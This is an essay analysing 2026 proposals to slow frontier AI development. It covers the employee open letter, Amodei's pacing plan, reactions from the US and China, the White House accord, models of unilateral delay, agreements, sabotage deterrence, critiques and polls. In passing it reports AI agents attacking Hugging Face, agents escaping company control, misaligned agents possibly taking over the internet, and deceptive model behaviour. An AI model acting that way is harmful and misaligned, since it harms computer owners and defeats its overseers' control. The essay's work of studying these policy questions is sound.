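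In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and AI might then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

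Like people who want to race, the signatories think a developer that slows down alone will be worse off. They conclude that developers need a way to slow down together.

They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was wise, because people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to prepare for it. He also reprints a count from 28 July. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The letter was only about a day old, so we can't infer much about the people who had not signed.

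On 12 September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
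2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers. The Indian Express reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would host evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

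### How the two governments answered

Reporters asked Donald Trump about the proposal the next day at his resort in Ireland. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. A day later he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. According to Mint, he added that the critics were playing into the hands of people who might include China.

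Trump was using the overtaking argument, but he was also denying the danger. The denial matters more, because if nobody could lose control of a superintelligence, the main reply to the overtaking argument would fail, and the only question left would be who builds one first.

Asked about Amodei's essay, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. In the essay, Amodei had also urged the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On the day it appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to obstruct innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering'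 about its AI development* (2026).

Trump and Chinese state media each suspected that calls for a slowdown might serve the other's country. Americans who expected China to press on could cite Guo's reply, and Chinese officials who thought Washington wanted dominance could quote Trump. Before his summit with Xi Jinping later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

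These statements are weak evidence about what either government would do if the other offered to stop, because neither made such an offer. Guo was responding to a company executive who wanted to restrict China's chips, and Trump was responding to American businessmen. Governments would probably talk like this both in a prisoner's dilemma and in a trust dilemma where negotiations had not yet begun.

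The Chinese government acknowledges the danger more openly than Trump does. Its internet regulator has published a safety framework that stresses the need to monitor whether AI is outpacing people's ability to control it. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. He did not offer to slow AI development, and executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown.

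At the summit, the two governments set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of what Trump now calls "super intelligence" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither agreement limits what anyone may build, but the channel could be valuable if a company lost control of AI agents and they attacked computers in the other country. The attack might look like a government's work, and the victim would need to find out quickly that it was not.

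On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this voluntary agreement, companies that train frontier models should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all three. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

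The accord resembles Amodei's first step and part of his second, since the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But it does not limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

In November Amodei outlined a possible federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier AI more generally. He still rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He thus accepts in principle the main reply to the argument from rivals, because a developer who expects to fail gains nothing by failing first. He keeps building because he thinks careful developers can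 make the risks very small.

### Four ways to slow down

Proposals for slowing down differ in how they deal with the "someone else" of the overtaking argument.

| Proposal | What the rival does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone while ahead | Continues, but stays behind for a time | The slowdown outlasts the lead |
| Agreement among companies in democracies | Other companies slow down, China continues | China catches up, or a company refuses to join |
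| Verified international agreement | Slows down too | A government refuses, or cheats without detection |
| Threat of sabotage | Holds back for fear of attack | Nobody can tell how close a project is, or an attack leads to war |

#### Slowing down alone while ahead

Let *L* be the leader's lead in months. Suppose the rival gains *k* months on the leader for every month by which the leader delays its own progress. After a total delay of *D* months, the lead is *L* − *kD*. It reaches zero when

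*D* = *L*/*k*

If the rival does all its own research, its speed does not depend on the leader's, so *k* is 1. A country with a seven-month lead can then delay by seven months before it loses first place.

A rival that depends on the leader gains less when the leader slows down. Suppose a share *f* of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader and slows in proportion to the leader. The remaining 1 − *f* continues at the old speed, so *k* = 1 − *f*. The table shows the longest delay for leads within the range of recent estimates.

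| Lead | Rival does all its own research (*k* = 1) | Half its progress is copied (*k* = 0.5) | Three-quarters is copied (*k* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research. With a seven-month lead, the United States could delay by a year on its own if *k* were below about 0.58, and by two years if it were below 0.29. In practice it would have to end the delay earlier, because few governments would want to use up the whole lead. If it wanted to keep three months of its lead and *k* were 0.5, it could delay by only eight months.

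Nobody has measured *k*. *America First*, a newsletter essay about whether the United States could pace AI by itself, points out that American companies sometimes say both that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copying and that China would take over if American companies slowed down. If the first claim is true, the second is doubtful. The essay calls this speculation and suggests that researchers estimate how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. AI Futures Project also expects an American slowdown to slow China.

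If dependence fades, as it does in Gan's model of a leader and a follower six months behind, the formula overestimates how long the follower needs to catch up. The follower would need about 32 months to catch up with a leader that stopped if its initial dependence of 81% lasted (*k* = 0.19). In the model it needs only 12 months, which corresponds to an average *k* of 0.5.

Some policies that lengthen the lead also raise *k*. If better defences against distillation increased the American lead from seven months to ten but raised *k* from 0.5 to 0.8, the longest possible delay would fall from 14 months to 12.5. Chip controls work differently because they slow the rival's own research. If they slowed it by a tenth, the leader could also go a tenth slower, without losing any of its lead, for as long as the controls worked. This may be the strongest argument for Amodei's combination of pacing and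 export controls, though it gives China another reason to call the whole plan containment.

AI Futures Project has proposed several ways for the US government to impose a slowdown, and thinks it could begin with almost no preparation:

- Stop companies from improving their most capable models for a time, for example by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Require them to use at least, say, 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the results and most of the code from that research.
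- Let them use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Set a maximum level of risk, with outside assessors to judge whether each company stays below it.

The second option relies on publication because regulators could hardly tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. A company that had to share its discoveries with competitors would have little reason to disguise one as the other. But Chinese developers could read the results too, and anything useful would help them catch up.

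AI Futures Project supposes that limits on risk could lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The 75% is the figure Gan borrowed for a race at full speed. Both numbers are guesses, but a 40% risk is still too high, which is why the project's forecasters want an international agreement as soon as possible.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has objected that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. This is a good objection to a moratorium with no time limit, but a weaker one to a delay shorter than *L*/*k*. A government attempting such a delay would still have to resume development on time without knowing *L* or *k* precisely.

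#### Agreements among companies

A blog post from AI Impacts asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all warn of the danger, don't agree to pause. It suggests that four such resourceful people could probably win over the others they needed and find a way to check on one another.

One obstacle to a joint slowdown is competition law, which is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei has asked the US government for an exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety. Another obstacle is that each company needs to know what the others are doing internally. Embedded evaluators are mainly meant to provide that information, and Fudenberg and Koh also suggest them for their model of two firms.

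An agreement of this kind would answer the argument that if one American company holds back, another will build superintelligence. It would not stop China, so its members could still delay by only about *L*/*k*. But each company could use the American lead over China, which is much longer than any company's lead over its American competitors. When the leading American company is only weeks ahead of the others, its own lead gives it almost no time for safety.

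#### An agreement between countries

Only an agreement with China could extend the delay much further. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. Later the two countries might agree on a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He thinks a complete global pause is unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify.

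Amodei also hopes that the United States can widen its lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. But he fears that misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so negotiations that begin years from now might come too late.

China might also refuse an agreement that left it permanently behind. An editorial in China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). The editorial also urged the United States and China to cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China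 would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why Americans should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to give them that advantage.

American negotiators may therefore have to choose between using chip controls to keep China behind and offering to relax them in return for inspections and a shared limit. The controls give the United States more leverage in negotiations if it is willing to give some of them up.

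#### Deterrence by sabotage

The fourth approach, described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), does not depend on a signed agreement. Dan Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world with AI would sabotage the rival's project. Every great power can make this threat, so none could expect to win a race. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

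A government would first spy on the project. It might then escalate to secretly tampering with training runs, launching cyberattacks on the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bombing the building. To reduce the risk of a wider war, the three recommend that governments say in advance what they would attack and why, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

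If the threat is credible, it undermines two steps of the overtaking argument. A rival that expects sabotage may not build superintelligence, and we should not expect rivals to let us build it first either. A credible threat would also deter a government that denies any danger of losing control, because that government would still fear an attack.

The main difficulty is timing an attack, which must come before the system is strong enough to protect itself but after the attacker is fairly sure the system is dangerous. A dangerous step in AI could be harder to recognise than a nuclear launch, because it might be a new algorithm running in a data centre that also serves millions of customers. A government that waited for proof could be too late, but attacking on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary product. Sabotage may also only delay the rival. If an attack set the rival back six months,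 the attacker would have to repeat it twice a year against a target that was getting harder to hit.

Deterrence might still last long enough to make an agreement attractive. A country that expected its rival to wreck any secret project would lose little by letting inspectors in.

### Three objections to the proposals

#### The companies would write their own rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company already has the testing and auditing practices he wants the government to require of everyone. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale.

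Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Supervisors inside banks have some power because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works alongside Anthropic employees and earns a fifth of their pay may eventually apply to join them. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026), one of the July signatories, replies to people who suspect such motives. He knows some of the others who signed and believes they are sincere. He suspects that critics look for a hidden motive partly because it is frightening to think that insiders really are this worried.

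Both men could be right, since a sincere person can propose rules that suit their employer. A speed limit would hurt the front-runner most, since that company has the most to gain from going faster. But a limit could also keep the companies in their present order, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage. Karpf's objection is a good reason for a law with penalties and publicly paid inspectors, but not for thinking that the danger is imaginary or that racing is safe.

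#### The slowdown would be too small

Other critics accept Amodei's fears and want him to do more about them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of adopting good safety practices so that competitors copy them. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic is encouraging its competitors to copy inadequate safety practices while speeding up their development of AI.

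He does support much of the November essay, including its answer to people who cite China. In it, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

How long a slowdown needs to last depends on how hard alignment is. An extra year or two could make a large difference if researchers mainly need time to study the deceptive behaviour of current models. If they need decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a short delay would only postpone the disaster.

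#### People would die waiting

Delay also harms people. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die every year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 30 million more deaths.

Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Supporters of a slowdown hope for much larger reductions, but someone who thinks the total risk is one in a thousand should reject the delay, because it could lower the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. The calculation probably overstates the number of lives lost to a delay, because under most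 of these proposals companies could keep selling their existing models, and doctors and scientists could keep using them.

### What the public and AI researchers want

A slowdown that costs money and risks lives needs public support, at least in a democracy. Recent polls suggest it would have some in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from 24–28 September 2026. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

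The poll also asked what the government should prioritize. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with countries like China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). One respondent, a science teacher from Utah, said she did not understand why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it.

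But people rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September, suggests that many want both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people preferred to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These wishes are compatible if the slowdown is shorter than the American lead or if China slows down too, but they would conflict if the United States stopped alone for several years.

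Polls about superintelligence show similar majorities. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but Roussel and colleagues note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. They also cite 2023 polling in which about 60% backed a six-month pause. These figures are close to the 64% in the AP-NORC poll, but the questions differ too much for a comparison to show whether opinion has changed.

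Researchers seem more divided than the public, at least in older data. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of a rival cannot explain why so few wanted to slow down. Opinion may have shifted a great deal since then. The July letter suggests that it has among people inside the leading companies, but its signatories are not a random sample.

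An American majority for slowing down is no evidence against the premise that someone else will build superintelligence, because polls of Americans don't measure whether China or another company would hold back. Public support could still affect a rival's decision, since Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe an American promise to slow down if voters were likely to punish a president who broke it. So far there is little sign of such pressure from voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

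A more useful poll would ask the same people whether the United States should slow down if China does not, and whether it should do so if inspectors can confirm that China has. The difference between the answers would show how much of the reluctance to slow down comes from fear of the rival.
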